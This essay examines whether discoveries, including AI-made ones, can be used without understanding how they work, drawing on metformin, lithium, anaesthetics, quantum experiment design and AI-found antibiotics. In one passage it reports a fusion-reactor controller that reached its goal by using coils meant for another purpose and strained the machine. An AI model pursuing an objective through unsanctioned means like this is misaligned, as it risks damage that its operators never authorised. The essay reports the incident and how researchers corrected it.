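# Using scientific discoveries without understanding how they work: therapies, materials and policies

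## The claim that a discovery must be understood before it can be used

People have often put a discovery to use before anyone could explain it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) gives two examples from medicine. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. Such a result is called an unexplained finding, meaning that people have shown that it holds but nobody can say how or why.

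AI systems that search for molecules, materials and proofs could make discoveries that people can use but not explain far more common. James Evans and Eamon Duede, in *After science*, write that human control of nature is beginning to outpace human understanding of it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on how alien the reasoning of language models may be to people, raises the possibility that humans could test and use technologies and proofs without having the concepts needed to understand why they work.

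One view is that doctors, engineers and regulators cannot act on a discovery for long, if at all, unless they understand it. The computational biologist Matthew Carter argues in *The Legibility Problem* (2026) that AI-made discoveries will become therapies, materials and public policies only if they stay legible to the institutions that turn knowledge into those things.

### Carter's argument

In a hypothetical case, a hospital asks an AI system for a treatment for a chronic kidney disease. The system returns the structure of one molecule, a daily dose, and a prediction that patients who take it will lose kidney function half as fast as they otherwise would. It gives no reason, and when researchers ask for one, they get nothing they can use.

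Carter starts from the premise that a discovery has to be applied in the physical world to be useful. Before the kidney molecule can be used as a treatment, chemists have to make it, clinics have to test it in patients, a regulator has to permit its sale, and doctors have to learn of it through journals and guidelines. They all work with human concepts and for human readers, so a finding has to reach them in a form they can use.

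The argument so far would apply to any discovery. AI matters to it because human researchers share their concepts with the institutions that receive their work, and an AI system might not. Carter sees no intrinsic reason for AI scientists to keep to human categories, and thinks AI agents that mostly exchange results with one another could develop their own conventions. Carter draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientific revolutions replace a field's basic concepts along with its conclusions, as germ theory and quantum mechanics did. Past changes on that scale took generations to absorb, but AI might compress one into years or months. Carter grants that real breakthroughs may require some loss of legibility, and sees the main danger as correct and valuable discoveries going unused because no institution can interpret or apply them. Carter proposes building archives and explanatory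 tools for AI-made findings, and explicitly rejects slowing down.

Much depends on Carter's premise that the institutions stay human. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), a perspective on AI in physics, raises the possibility that AI agents will pass discoveries to one another that they cannot explain to people, and that human attempts to understand them would only slow the agents down. Some steps could work that way. A robotic laboratory could make the kidney molecule on the system's instructions with no chemist present. But a patient still has to swallow it, and someone has to be accountable for allowing that, so Carter's premise seems to hold, at least for those steps.

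### A weak claim and a strong one

"Legible" here means in a form that people and their institutions can identify, check and act on. Political theorists used the word earlier to describe how states made their populations easier to administer through surnames, censuses and standard measures. Legibility can involve little knowledge, as when a surname lets a tax office find a person about whom it knows almost nothing else.

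By this standard, the kidney molecule is already fairly legible. A chemist can read its structure, a doctor can read the dose, and a laboratory can measure the predicted effect from blood samples. Only the reason for that effect is missing, and Carter's essay supports two different answers to whether this matters.

The weak claim is that legibility is "a matter of degree" and that using a discovery takes some of it. Carter leaves open how much. The claim is hard to dispute, because if the system had described its molecule in a notation that no chemist could decode, nobody could have made it.

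Later in the essay, Carter makes the strong claim that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". This is false if interpreting a finding means explaining why it holds. Anaesthesia and lithium are counterexamples, and so is the diabetes drug metformin, which Carter cites in the same essay as a success whose mechanism is still not fully known. If interpreting a finding only means working out what it states and what one would do with it, the strong claim adds little to the weak one.

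Even Heidari and Mohseni, who defend human understanding as one of the indispensable aims of science, do not hold the strong claim that a discovery must be understood before it can be used. They accept that doctors can use a treatment that has worked in clinical trials while researchers go on trying to explain it, provided that it is labelled in the scientific record as verified but not yet understood.

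Carter never chooses between the two readings of "interpreted", but a regulator's decision could depend on which one is meant. A regulator who held the strong claim in its demanding sense would have to refuse the kidney molecule until someone explained how it works, however well patients did in trials. One who held only the weak claim would ask what else there was to know and whether the trials had already covered it.

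### The system, the finding and the mechanism

Some of the confusion arises because "understanding" can mean understanding how the AI system works internally, the finding it produces, or the mechanism in nature that makes the finding true.

The inside of the system is the calculation that led from the hospital's request to this particular molecule. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study such calculations in neural networks, the layered programs behind most current AI. Some policy documents use Carter's word, legibility, for a related aim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as the capacity to represent an AI agent's planning, tool choices and intermediate reasoning in terms that users and affected outsiders can follow. Carter sets aside the problem of understanding the system's inside and asks whether people will understand,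 or be able to control, what it produces.

In the kidney case, the finding is that a particular molecule, at a particular dose, slows the loss of kidney function in patients with a particular disease. A person can understand this finding, and say what evidence would count against it, without knowing why it would be true.

The reason a discovery works is its mechanism, the parts and processes by which a cause produces its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* quotes a 1996 definition by Stuart Glennan, arguably the first in the recent literature. It describes a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts according to direct causal laws. *Thinking About Mechanisms*, by Machamer, Darden and Craver, instead defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. Nobody in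 the invented case knows how the kidney molecule works, but the entities might be the molecule itself, a protein on the wall of a small artery, and the filter that the artery feeds. The activities would then be the molecule binding the protein, the artery relaxing, and the pressure on the filter falling.

Knowing one of these does not mean knowing the others. Suppose interpretability researchers traced the system's calculation and found that it had matched the molecule to a pattern in the records of patients who took related compounds. They would know why the system chose the molecule, but still not what the molecule does in a kidney.

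People can also reach a well-founded result with the help of a system whose workings they don't understand. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes how mathematicians did this with knots. They suspected a link between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic one called its signature, so they trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry. The network's accuracy was about 0.78, compared with 0.25 for chance, which suggested that a link existed. They then measured which geometric properties contributed most to the predictions and based a conjecture on the top three. Computer-built counterexamples disproved the first version, so the mathematicians refined it and proved the result without relying on the network.

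Duede's other case is similar. A network predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The best existing theory scored 0.583. Seismologists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three, previously thought irrelevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions.

Duede concludes from these cases that the opacity of a system does not matter as long as people treat its output only as a suggestion and justify it by other means. It does matter when they treat the output as a finding in its own right or base a high-stakes decision on it. If doctors prescribed the kidney molecule on the strength of the system's past record alone, they would be relying on a calculation that nobody can inspect. If they ran a trial first, the case for the drug would rest on the trial instead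 of the calculation.

But the similarity to the knot example ends there, because the mathematicians finished with a proof they could follow, while a trial yields a measured difference between two groups of patients without explaining the mechanism. Carter is concerned with both the finding and the mechanism, and a successful trial settles only whether the finding holds.

### What readers replied

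Readers raised several objections in comments on the essay at its publisher, Asimov Press. One argued that checking an answer is often much easier than coming up with it. If an AI names a molecule that cures Alzheimer's disease, this reader wrote, people should ask how the AI reached its conclusion and how the molecule works, and should also check for themselves. Admir Greljo, a particle theorist whom Claire Malone interviewed for *AI’s black box problem* (2026), similarly argued that because science rests on reproducible results, humans could check an AI's work by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions.

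Testing the kidney molecule seems easier than finding it. Chemists might search for decades without success, whereas a trial could show in a few years whether the molecule works. The trial would still be slow and expensive, but no stage of it would require knowing why the molecule works.

Another reader doubted that every result would allow such a check. A chess program shows its superiority by winning, but an AI that announced a truth beyond human comprehension might have no way to demonstrate it, and people would have to take it on faith. A third reader cited a human precedent, Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. The proof appeared around 2012 and runs to hundreds of pages. Other mathematicians needed years to assess it, since they could check it only by understanding it and hardly anyone could.

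In mathematics that obstacle is shrinking. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results from an internal model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. As Heidari and Mohseni note, such a check can show that a proof is correct even if no human understands it. But it only shows that the formal statement follows, so somebody still has to read that statement and confirm that it expresses the intended theorem. Similarly, the organisers of the kidney trial must know what the molecule is supposed to do before they can measure whether it does it. Testing can replace an explanation, but only for a finding about something people can observe or compute, a condition that is a version of Carter's weak claim.

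Some replies to the essay pointed out that few people who use satellite navigation understand the theory of relativity it depends on, and that society already divides up its understanding in this way. This is true, but it shows only that users can do without understanding when there are physicists to ask. Heidari and Mohseni argue that relying on an expert differs from relying on an unexplained AI output because the expert's understanding exists somewhere in the community, where others can question it and hold the expert to account. In the kidney case, a statistician could defend the trial and a chemist could vouch for the purity of the tablets. But if patients began to fall ill in an unexpected way, nobody could say whether the molecule was a likely cause, or which patients to worry about next.

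One commenter at Asimov Press would treat a conclusion that nobody can explain as another natural effect, "like a drug that works without us understanding the effect". This is the most direct challenge to the strong claim, and medical history supports it. It is less reassuring about a new molecule, because confidence in the older drugs rests partly on decades of use, which the kidney molecule lacks.

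One reader also objected to Carter's starting point, arguing that discoveries can be worth having without being useful and that much good science never finds an application. Carter could accept this, since the essay's premise is about utility. The objection also does little to support unexplained findings. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), an essay on AI-driven science, distinguishes science as a tool for solving problems from science as a humanly intelligible account of why the world is as it is. A discovery with no use is usually valuable because it contributes to that account. A kidney molecule that nobody could explain and nobody took would neither solve a problem nor add to the account, so the value of an unexplained finding depends mainly on its use.

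### The question at each step

Carter does not say how much people must know before they can act, and no single amount will suit every institution in the chain. Each step needs its own answer to what must be known, who must know it, and whether testing can replace that knowledge.

The chemists who make the kidney molecule need its exact structure and a way to confirm that they have made the right molecule, but they do not need to know how it works. The doctors who first give it to people need a safe starting dose and some idea of which harms to look for. Animal tests can provide part of this, though doctors who knew the mechanism would know where to look. Later, a family doctor sees a patient with the kidney disease who takes two other medicines and is twenty years older than anyone in the trial. The doctor needs to know whether the trial result applies to this patient, and no test has covered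 the case.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* cites this last difficulty in its case for explanation: people find it harder to map a model's limits when it predicts without explaining. More testing can widen the range in which a discovery is known to work, but the difficulty of testing varies greatly with the subject. An engineer can break several hundred samples of an unexplained alloy before building anything with it, whereas a finance ministry with an unexplained tax recommendation has only one economy and may be unable to try the advice in full before adopting it.

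## Judging how much is understood: degrees instead of yes or no

Before anyone decides what to test about an unexplained finding, it helps to write down what people already know about it. Asking whether they understand it invites a yes or a no, and for most treatments neither answer is much use. Five narrower questions give a better record:

- Identity: what exactly is the thing, and how do people make it?
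- Effect: what does it do?
- Range: under which conditions does the effect hold?
- Steps: which intermediate steps between cause and effect do people know?
- Theory: is there a general theory from which the effect would follow?

The list is only for organising notes. The answers do not add up to a score, and a question can have a good answer even when the one above it is blank. For the kidney molecule, the AI system has supplied the structure, but chemists would have to work out the recipe. The entry under effect is a prediction and should be marked as one. The other entries are blank. A successful trial would fill in the effect and part of the range.

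Three older treatments show how different the gaps can look.

| | Metformin | Lithium | General anaesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | One small molecule | A simple ion, taken as a salt | Many unrelated substances, each well characterised |
| Effect | Lowers blood sugar, especially after meals | Steadies mood in bipolar disorder | Reversible unconsciousness |
| Range | Varies with how patients take it and perhaps with the stage of diabetes | Safe blood levels are known, but nobody can predict who will respond | Effective concentrations are known for each drug |
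| Steps | One step in the gut has strong support in mice | Many effects on cells, none firmly tied to the benefit | Many molecular targets, with no agreement on which matter most |
| Theory | Ordinary cell metabolism accounts for part of the effect | No accepted theory of the disorder | No accepted theory of consciousness |

### Metformin: the gut or the liver

Doctors prescribe metformin more than any other drug for type 2 diabetes, and the usual explanation is that it makes the liver release less glucose. *The Molecular Mechanisms of Metformin’s Action on Blood Lipid Profile*, a 2026 review, still gives that explanation but notes that researchers debate how the drug does it. One proposal was that metformin blocks complex I, a large protein assembly that helps mitochondria turn food into usable energy. But blocking complex I takes a very high concentration of the drug, which patients on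 normal doses reach only in their intestines.

Sebo, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Metformin inhibits mitochondrial complex I in intestinal epithelium to promote glycaemic control*, therefore tested whether metformin works by blocking complex I in the gut. They bred mice whose gut lining makes a yeast enzyme that does part of complex I's job and that metformin does not block. If the drug works this way, these mice should resist it, and they did. In ordinary mice, metformin drew extra glucose into the intestine and lowered blood sugar. In the altered mice, the extra uptake disappeared and blood sugar fell by less.

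It still fell somewhat, perhaps because metformin has other targets or because the yeast enzyme is an imperfect substitute, since it does not pump protons as complex I does. This is still strong evidence for a step, because the researchers changed the step and the outcome changed with it. The main limitation is that the experiment used male mice.

Evidence from people also suggests that metformin acts partly in the gut. According to *Metformin increases glycolysis and the stress-induced cytokine GDF15 but not FGF21*, a 2026 study, the drug is 30 to 300 times more concentrated in the intestine than in the blood, and it lowers glucose less when given through a vein than when swallowed. Researchers don't yet know how much of the benefit comes from the gut and how much from the liver. The answer may depend on the patient, since Sebo and colleagues cite several studies in which metformin didn't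 reduce glucose production in people with prediabetes or early diabetes.

Even this partial account is useful. Berberine, a plant compound with a different structure, also blocks complex I, so Sebo and colleagues expected it to work through the same step. In the altered mice, it did not lower blood sugar at all. The gut step also explains why metformin makes the intestine soak up the glucose-like tracer used in certain cancer scans, which can hide a tumour. By the early 2010s, doctors were already taking patients off the drug before these scans, although they did not know what caused the effect.

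### Lithium: many effects on cells

Lithium is a simple substance, and its early history as a drug owes almost nothing to a correct explanation. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, recounts that the psychiatrist John Cade tried it for mania because of a theory about uric acid that turned out to be false. Cardiologists later recommended lithium chloride as a substitute for table salt, and patients in many countries died of lithium poisoning. Flame spectrometry made the drug usable by letting doctors measure the amount of lithium in a patient's blood. Mogens Schou, a Danish psychiatrist, found first in dogs that lithium was safe if blood levels stayed within a certain range, which he set by observation.

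Researchers have since found that lithium affects almost every biochemical system they have examined. For two decades the leading idea was that it calms overactive nerve cells by blocking an enzyme that recycles inositol, a small molecule used in cell signalling. In 2020 Belmaker's own laboratory reported testing this idea with ebselen, which blocks the same enzyme and lowers inositol in the brain. Ebselen did not reproduce lithium's effects in key behavioural tests.

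The main rival is GSK-3, an enzyme involved in many cell processes. Reviews differ in how they describe its role. *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (2025) lists one form of GSK-3 among lithium's best-described targets, and *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* (2026) counts inhibition of GSK-3 as a key mechanism. Belmaker objects that lithium inhibits the enzyme only at or above the top of the dose range patients take, and concludes that the mechanism is unknown. *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder* (2026) takes a middle position, in which several actions inside the cell converge.

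These authors disagree less than they seem to. They agree that lithium inhibits GSK-3 in the laboratory, but not on whether this is how it steadies a patient's mood. Belmaker also criticizes each theory for producing no new drug, which seems too harsh a test. Chemists have not managed to make a GSK-3 inhibitor that reaches the brain and is suitable for trials, so that theory has never been fairly tested. The ebselen result is better evidence because it came from a direct test of the proposed step.

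The gap has practical consequences. Belmaker points out that no laboratory test predicts which patients will respond to lithium and that chemists have no rational way to design a better version. Several drugs with quite different actions also treat bipolar disorder, which may mean that the diagnosis covers more than one illness.

### General anaesthetics: too many targets

More than 300 million patients a year receive a general anaesthetic, according to figures cited in *Windows to Consciousness* (2025). The drugs have little in common chemically. They include xenon, a noble gas, and propofol, an oily liquid that anaesthetists inject.

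An early general theory of how anesthetics work did not last. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* (2025) traces the research from the first success with ether in 1846 to the lipid theory of about 1900, which held that anesthetics act in the fatty material of cells. Researchers later turned to proteins in the membranes of nerve cells, and many articles now describe the anesthetic propofol as "GABAergic", after the GABA-A receptor, a protein through which nerve cells reduce one another's activity.

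Kale, Goldstein and Pandit (2026), in *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?*, checked the “GABAergic” label against 310 laboratory studies. They compared the concentrations at which each drug has half its maximum effect on different targets; a lower concentration means the drug is more potent. For propofol, the concentration was 5.44 micromolar at the most common GABA-A receptor in the human brain, 4.19 at an ion channel called HCN1, and 3.13 at one type of nicotinic receptor. Most of the other drugs were just as unselective, though etomidate, dexmedetomidine and ketamine came closer to being selective for one target.

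The differences in potency for propofol are less than twofold, which is too small to make the nicotinic receptor its true target but enough to undermine the idea that it has a single dominant one. Potency in a dish also cannot show which target matters in a living brain. Kale and colleagues address that question by citing an experiment in which mice without HCN1 needed a 47% higher dose to lose consciousness. HCN1 evidently contributes, but so do other targets, since the mice could still be anesthetized.

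Even a complete list of the proteins that anaesthetics act on would not explain how changes in them make a person unconscious. *Bridging neural circuits and clinical outcomes* (2026) notes that two prominent theories of consciousness agree that anaesthetics disrupt the brain's large-scale integration of information without silencing the brain entirely. Ketamine does not fit this account well, because the brain continues to process sensation under it. Anaesthetists manage without a full explanation by relying on known effective concentrations and watching the patient.

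### Grading the description and grading the people

Philosophers of science also treat understanding as a matter of degree. Machamer, Darden and Craver call a description of a mechanism a sketch when it has gaps in its stages, and Craver later placed sketches on a continuum that ends in an ideally complete description. This corresponds to the question about steps. The description of how metformin works is a sketch with one stage filled in. For lithium, researchers have many possible parts of a mechanism but no agreed account of how they fit together.

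Other accounts grade the person who understands. *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) separates pragmatic understanding from grasping a correct explanation. Someone has pragmatic understanding if they have acquired, through their own effort, the skills to manipulate a system reliably to achieve their goals, and they have more of it as those skills improve. An anaesthetist who can put a frail patient under and bring them back safely has a great deal of it, regardless of what remains unknown about how propofol works.

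Stuart argues that the two are connected because grasping an explanation takes skill. The philosopher Henk de Regt, for instance, holds that an explanation gives understanding only if it rests on a theory that the scientist has the skills to use. Stuart also describes a graded test that de Regt proposed with Barman and others in 2024. It assesses how complete a person's picture of a phenomenon is, whether they can produce explanations that fit the evidence, and how many correct inferences they can draw about what would happen if things were different. A doctor who knows only the trial results for metformin, for example, would have to guess what happens if a patient drinks it in small sips all day.

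The five questions do not cover who holds the answers, which matters for findings made by AI. Heidari and Mohseni address this by dividing a community's understanding into three capacities. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim along with its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim and reject it if necessary. Capability retention means that people keep the skills involved and do not come to depend wholly on one AI system.

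Understanding can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. Belmaker cannot explain how lithium works but can use trial data to dispute whether it works better than its rivals. After a good trial, the kidney molecule might rate well on critical assessment but badly on capability retention, if nothing but the AI system could adjust the molecule when a problem arose. Heidari and Mohseni think that heavy reliance on AI threatens capability retention and critical assessment more than comprehension.

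Heidari and Mohseni hold that understanding comes in degrees, but the label they would give to treatments such as lithium, verified but not yet understood, rests on a yes-or-no division. A finding is verified if someone has checked it by a method the research community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. It is understood if members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. This division works well for lithium and for a drug whose every step is familiar, but metformin is harder to place. Researchers can explain part of what it does and are arguing productively about the rest, so a label for such a drug would need a note on which part is understood.

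### Why counts of unexplained drugs disagree

The same difficulty affects attempts to count the drugs that nobody can explain. *Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes*, a 2012 study in the journal PNAS, cited reports that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target and that up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. The researchers predicted the missing targets by computer, then searched the literature and found that most of the predictions had already been confirmed but were missing from the databases. That left 13 drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) without a known target. Worldwide, the number fell from 352 to 44.

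The figure of 13 covers only targets, so it does not replace the 18%. It also depends on what counts as a target. In *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (2016), Santos, Ursu and colleagues counted a molecule as a target only if the drug binds to it directly and that binding is responsible for the benefit. They found targets for 1,578 of about 1,670 drugs, leaving roughly 5% without one. Where the evidence conflicted, they chose the most plausible candidate, and where they could not tell which of several related proteins mattered, they listed them all. A stricter rule would have left more drugs without a target.

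Their example of dronedarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, shows how such rules can affect whether a drug counts as explained, because sources describe its mechanism differently. Its official label lists the mechanism as unknown. One database listed 18 proteins for it, all marked as uncertain, while another listed a single potassium channel and a third gave no primary target.

Newer databases do not show how many drugs remain unexplained. Halip, Avram and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring DrugCentral*, report protein targets for 1,905 of the 4,959 drugs in their collection. The other 3,054 are not necessarily unexplained, because some drugs act on something other than a protein and a missing entry may only mean that nobody has recorded the answer. In ChEMBL, another large database, curators leave the target field empty for drugs without a molecular target, such as antioxidants, so an empty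 field does not mean that the mechanism is unknown (Hunter, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2025, *Drug and Clinical Candidate Drug Data in ChEMBL*).

Regulators still approve some drugs whose mechanisms are unclear. In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Lau and Seifert (2025) classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, or about 8%. For the European Medicines Agency, the figure was 12 of 424, or about 3%. The European agency did not approve 32 of the FDA's 49, so the gap may reflect which products reached each agency more than how well scientists can explain them.

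All the counts based on targets are also limited because a target is only the start of a mechanism. Trapotsi, Hosseini-Gerami and Bender (2021), in *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, call it a relatively "shallow" level of detail. Once a drug binds its target, signals pass along chains of other proteins, genes become more or less active, and the cell changes its behaviour, often differently in different tissues. The breast cancer drug trastuzumab, for example, binds a receptor called HER2. Because researchers know which signalling pathway this affects as well as the target, doctors can try to act on that pathway at another point if a tumour's HER2 mutates so that the drug no longer works.

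A wrong entry under steps can do more harm than a blank. Trapotsi and colleagues describe Dimebon, an old allergy drug that went into trials for Alzheimer's disease because researchers thought it stabilised mitochondria. It failed in a large trial, and later work suggested that it acted mainly on histamine and serotonin receptors. Trapotsi and colleagues think that studying the mechanism earlier could have prevented the failure, though they have the benefit of hindsight. Cade's theory of lithium was also wrong, but lithium worked. The plausibility of the proposed mechanism was not a reliable guide to whether either drug would help patients.

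### Is there a minimum?

To use a scientific finding at all, people may need to know some minimum, perhaps what the therapy, material or policy is, how to make it or carry it out, and what it does. Describing understanding as a matter of degree can suggest instead that any amount of knowledge is enough.

To meet the requirement of identity, users need a dependable way of getting the same thing again, even if they can't fully describe it. Doctors had to recognise foxglove to treat heart failure with its leaves, but they did so long before chemists knew what the leaves contained. Some modern products also lack a complete structural description, and the way they are made can become part of their identity. For example, Hunter and colleagues note that ChEMBL has separate entries for the human form of von Willebrand factor, a protein that helps blood to clot, and the form that manufacturers make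 with recombinant DNA.

They also need an effect, or there would be no reason to use the discovery. If the effect is only predicted, as with the kidney molecule, giving the molecule to a patient is an experiment.

The cardiologists who recommended lithium chloride knew what it was, how to obtain it and that it tasted salty, but they did not know how much a patient could safely take. A workable minimum of understanding therefore has to include some of the safe range as well as identity, recipe and effect. That means at least a dose that people have tested and a way to tell when a patient has exceeded it. Schou's blood tests supplied both.

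So there is a threshold, and it doesn't include the steps or the theory. But they help us work out which untested conditions are likely to matter. Sebo and colleagues gave obese mice metformin in their drinking water for a month, and it didn't lower their blood sugar, although a single dose delivered to the stomach had. Their explanation is that the drug has to arrive in a surge to reach a high enough concentration in the gut lining. Someone who knew only that metformin lowers blood sugar would have had little reason to suspect that sipping it would work differently from taking it all at once.

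## Reproducing an unexplained result in the laboratory

A detail as small as how a mouse takes metformin can determine whether the drug lowers its blood sugar. Researchers who know how a treatment works can guess that such a detail matters. An unexplained result needs fuller instructions, because researchers trying to reproduce it have to copy as much of the original procedure as they can.

Suppose the hospital asks a university laboratory to test the kidney molecule in rats before any patient takes it. The laboratory first needs the molecule's full structure and a standard of purity. It also needs a procedure that a second laboratory could follow, including the dose, timing, route of administration and strain of rat. Finally, it needs a measurement that could show the prediction to be wrong. It might compare how fast treated and untreated rats lose kidney function, and decide beforehand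 how small a difference would count as failure.

Finally, the laboratory needs controls for artefacts, which are effects of the equipment or the handling that look like effects of the molecule. Some rats should get the same injections without the molecule, in case the injections themselves change the result. Other rats should get a batch made by different chemists, in case an impurity causes the result. The laboratory can do all this without knowing the mechanism, though knowing it would help in choosing which artefacts to check for.

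### Quantum experiments designed by computer

Physicists have built computer-designed experiments that people at first found hard to understand. Many produce entangled photons, particles of light whose measured properties are more strongly correlated than classical physics allows. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020), a review, notes that even a fairly small set of optical parts can allow more than 10^20 arrangements, far too many to try by hand.

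The physicist Mario Krenn describes an early case in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour. In 2014 Krenn wrote a program containing a mathematical description of each optical part in the laboratory. It assembled virtual parts at random, calculated the state of the photons that would come out, and kept useful assemblies as building blocks. Krenn allowed it two crystals, each able to emit a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, roughly as if both photons were red, both green or both blue. That seemed to allow at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but within a week the program found a state with ten.

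Krenn and his doctoral supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, needed a few days of discussion to see why. The program had arranged the photons' paths so that either crystal could have produced all of them, and in quantum mechanics both possibilities remained open at once. This supplied the extra dimension. Leonard Mandel's group had used a similar technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn had not known of it. Once the physicists understood the idea, they could extend it to many other cases by hand.

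Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, write that laboratories have built many experiments designed by such programs and that understanding a design usually takes weeks. To shorten that time, Krenn's group developed Theseus, an algorithm that represents an experiment as a graph and removes every part the experiment doesn't need. People can usually understand the simplified designs immediately.

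These designs are easier to act on than most unexplained findings. The program uses only parts that a laboratory can obtain, so the specification is complete from the start, and researchers can use known physics to predict what the whole arrangement will do. At first, though, they don't know why this arrangement works when others don't.

Wang, Hou and colleagues built one such design in Nanjing and reported the experiment in *Entangling independent particles by path identity* (2024). The design came from PyTheus, a later program introduced in *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022). The team could explain the design by the time they published, so the experiment is a better example of how people build and test such a design than of working without an explanation.

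The apparatus has four sources, each of which occasionally emits a pair of photons, and four paths for the photons to follow. The physicists count only the occasions when one photon arrives on each path. This can happen in two ways. If the first two sources fire, the photons on the outer paths are both vertically polarised (V), and if the other two fire, they are both horizontally polarised (H). The photons on the inner paths are vertical either way. Because nothing reveals which sources fired, the outer photons end up in the entangled state (|HH⟩ + |VV⟩)/√2, although they have never met.

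To test this, the team measured the polarisation of the outer photons at four combinations of angles and combined the correlations into a number called S. If each photon carried its own predetermined results, S could not exceed 2. The team measured 2.27 ± 0.08, more than three standard deviations above that limit. They also compared the photons' state with the ideal one and got a score of 0.868, where 1 is a perfect match. In a harder version that detected only one of the inner photons, the score fell to 0.614, still above 0.5, the maximum for photons without entanglement.

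This is a good test for an unexplained design because the limit of 2 does not depend on how the sources work. A physicist who had never seen the graph or the explanation could calculate S from the photon counts and find that the design had failed.

### What written instructions leave out

Much of the Nanjing experiment can be written down. Wang and colleagues give the wavelength of the laser pulses (404 nanometres), the type of crystal and the angles of the plates that rotate the polarisation. They also explain that photons reaching the same path by different routes must arrive together, which they achieve by moving mirrors. Some photons drift sideways inside the crystal, so the team added a second crystal of the same thickness, turned by 180 degrees, to bring them back.

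A newcomer could read all of this and still struggle to align the mirrors, which presumably takes practice, like most delicate laboratory work. But the instructions can include what a good alignment achieves, so the newcomer can check by measurement when they have reached it. A clear test like this makes up for some of the skill that written instructions can't convey.

Reproducing a result in the laboratory helps less when the missing knowledge is about what to avoid. Dharna and colleagues recount how researchers trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place in a fusion reactor. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the reactor's physicists had thought impossible. But it used coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine, and the physicists asked the researchers never to use that strategy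 again. The researchers removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it, and the new version worked without the strain.

No engineer would have used the coils that way, so nobody had thought to forbid it. A laboratory that adopts an unexplained procedure from an AI system should expect similar gaps in the rules. People who know the equipment should check how the procedure affects it, even if the procedure passes its test.

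### Halicin and enterololin

Antibiotics are easy to test even when no one knows how they work. A microbiologist grows bacteria with and without the drug and can see within about a day whether it stops their growth.

Halicin was an early success for machine learning. The review *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics* describes how Jonathan Stokes and colleagues trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules to predict which would stop the gut bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They ranked new candidates by the network's scores, then chose among the best by structure and availability. One was halicin, which chemists already knew as an inhibitor of the enzyme c-Jun N-terminal kinase. It stopped *E. coli* in the laboratory and worked against two other dangerous bacteria in mice. Stokes's team published the result in 2020.

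Researchers quickly found an explanation. Another review, *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs*, reports that halicin destroys the difference in acidity that bacteria maintain across their membranes. Four years later, researchers sequenced resistant bacteria for a 2024 study, *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug*, and found mutations mainly in genes for making proteins, transporting substances and chemically altering nitro groups. These mutations don't overturn the first explanation, because they show how bacteria escape the drug, which may differ from how it kills them.

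The same study found that rats clear halicin from the blood too fast for it to be suitable for infections that spread through the body. The researchers learned this by measuring the drug in the animals, since nothing about the acidity mechanism had suggested it.

AI played a different part in the work on enterololin, an antibiotic that Stokes's laboratory announced in October 2025. The laboratory found the molecule by screening rather than by using a model to select it. According to the 2026 review *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials*, the laboratory tested about 11,000 molecules against a strain of *E. coli* common in people with inflammatory bowel disease, then narrowed the list by size and other known properties. Enterololin stopped the bacteria at 16 micrograms per millilitre.

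Researchers then used AI to look for the mechanism. MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* describes how a model called DiffDock, which predicts how small molecules fit into proteins, took a few minutes to propose a target. This was LolCDE, a group of proteins that transports fat-bearing proteins inside the bacterium. Stokes's laboratory checked the proposal in three ways:

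- They bred *E. coli* that could survive enterololin and found that the mutations lay in the genes for LolCDE.
- They recorded which genes the bacteria switched on or off when exposed to the drug.
- They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make the bacteria produce less of the suspected target.

All three experiments pointed to the same transport system. The work took about six months, compared with the usual 18 months to two years or more. In the university's own announcement, *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD*, Dillon (2025) calls the AI's successful prediction a global first as far as the researchers know. The prediction may have been less surprising than this suggests, because the 2026 review says that the laboratory was already looking for molecules that act on this transport system after finding one called abaucin. The evidence for the target comes from the three experiments,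 so its strength doesn't depend on how the prediction was made.

### A right answer for an irrelevant reason

The laboratory test confirmed the network's prediction that halicin would kill bacteria, but it did not show whether the prediction had a sound chemical basis.

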